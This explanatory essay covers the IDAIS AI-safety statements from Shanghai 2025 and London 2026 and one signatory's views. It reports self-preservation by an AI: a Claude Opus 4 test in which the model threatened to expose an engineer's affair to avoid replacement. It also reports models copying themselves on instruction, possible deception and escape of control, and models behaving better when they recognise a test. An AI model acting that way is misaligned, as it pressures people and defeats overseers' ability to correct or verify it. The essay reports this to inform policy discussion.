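The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of scientists and policy specialists, mostly from China and the West, that end in a signed statement. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, supports the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

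The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Safe AI Forum held it with two local research bodies, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Russell and Bengio. Gao, listed as a Fudan professor, had not signed any of the three earlier statements. Xue Lan, the chair of the national committee, had signed two of them and signed again in Shanghai.

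The signatories said that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to keep them safe and under control. Capability means that a system can do this, for instance when a researcher tells it to, and propensity means that it tends to do so without being told.

Two well-known earlier experiments illustrate the difference between capability and propensity. In December 2024 a team at Fudan that included Xudong Pan, another of the signatories, told two open-weight models to copy themselves and gave them the tools to run commands on a computer. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. This was evidence of capability, since the researchers had asked for the copying. In May 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails saying that a newer model would replace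 it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair, though nobody had told it to. This was evidence of propensity, but Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the result does not show how often a model would make such threats in ordinary work.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the Shanghai conference, identifies the claim about existing systems as the main change from earlier IDAIS statements, which had treated the danger as largely a future one. Concordia AI works on AI safety in China, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed the statement. The statement still makes the more serious claim that later systems may deceive people and escape their control altogether. That claim rests on an inference from the behaviour of today's models to that of much more capable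 ones, so a reader can accept the experiments and still doubt that their results extend that far.

The reporter Gu (2025) contrasts the Shanghai statement with the March 2024 Beijing statement in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*. In Gu's account, the Beijing statement focused on setting limits to prevent people from misusing AI, while the Shanghai statement focuses on keeping very capable systems aligned and under control. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, because the Beijing signatories also wanted to prohibit systems that could copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators.

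### The three calls

The signatories first asked for safety assurance from developers. They wanted governments to require companies to evaluate advanced models before release, have testers attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and continue monitoring them after release. Chinese companies had already promised some of this voluntarily. According to Concordia AI, 17 companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 and five more had signed by July 2025, but it found their published accounts of their work rather generic. A legal requirement would let a regulator ask for the details.

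The second call was for global red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. The red lines have to be verifiable, because a government that keeps to a limit wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. If states agreed to ban any model that copies itself to other computers without permission, inspectors would need access to each model, a test that all sides accepted, and proof that the model they tested was the one the company was running. They would also have to allow for the possibility that a model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets.

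The same problem came up at the Fudan workshop in March 2026, which the Safe AI Forum helped to organise. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher there, presented three approaches to verification between China and the United States, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih's colleagues Megan Cansfield and Ben Norman argued that different kinds of AI risk need different kinds of agreement. According to CGAIG, Gao's remarks on artificial general intelligence came in the discussion after these talks.

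The third call was for research on AI that is safe by design, with safety built into a system from the beginning. Most developers now train a capable model first and then correct its behaviour, and a clever user can sometimes undo the correction. One possible approach to safety by design is formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Concordia AI reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory is exploring this for code written by AI agents. Verifying code is easier than verifying the model that wrote it, because a program can have an exact specification, and nobody has yet specified exactly what it means for a model not to deceive people. Of the three calls, this one depends most on future scientific discoveries.

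After their discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS does not say which signatories were present.

### What the signature shows

By signing, Gao publicly accepted the text as a whole, but joint statements are compromises, and people sign them with different priorities and sometimes with private reservations about a sentence or two. Signing does not make someone an author or commit their employer. The list gives Gao's post at Fudan to identify Gao, as it does Sam Bowman's at Anthropic.

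Gao took little political risk in signing the statement. A state-backed laboratory co-hosted the meeting, and on 26 July, the day after it ended, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that people should always control AI. The 2021 ethical norms contain the same demand. The statement's claim about existing systems goes further than Li's remarks or the norms, but signing it was still well within what the government would accept from a Chinese scholar.

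Gao's views are clearer from Gao's other work, which supports some parts of the statement more than others. Gao had warned of loss of control and proposed "technological multilateralism" in 2023, and made similar remarks at the March 2026 workshop. The statement's second call, for international red lines, therefore fits what Gao was already saying.

Gao is a political scientist, so his signature adds much less support to the technical claims about whether current systems tend to resist control than those of Hinton or Russell, who have spent their careers in AI research. His expertise is more useful on how rival governments could agree on red lines and enforce them.

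### The London statement of 2026

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. It is unclear whether Gao signed the resulting statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an account from the university's institute for computer science, names Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell as signatories and mentions numerous others without naming them. Gao's signing in Shanghai is no reason to assume he also signed in London, since the signatories change from one meeting to the next. For example, Zeng Yi, the AI researcher whose governance index Gao's team wanted to improve on, signed the first three statements but is not on the Shanghai list.

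The signatories of the London statement, by contrast, were mainly concerned with people who use AI to attack others, which comes under disorder in Gao's scheme. In the full text, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they forecast that within a year small groups with minimal resources will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

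Several of their proposals are more specific than those from Shanghai. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested and, if necessary, have its release delayed. A legal compact would replace purely voluntary promises. Cyber defenders would get early access to new models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences.

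The signatories give special attention to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it. They suggest removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Gao's signature would be most informative on open-weight models, because he and Ye welcomed DeepSeek's open models in their 2025 paper as a counterweight to an order centred on the United States. Delaying or restricting such releases would weaken that counterweight. The two positions are compatible if developers can filter the data well enough to release models safely, but the signatories doubt that filtering will be enough for long.
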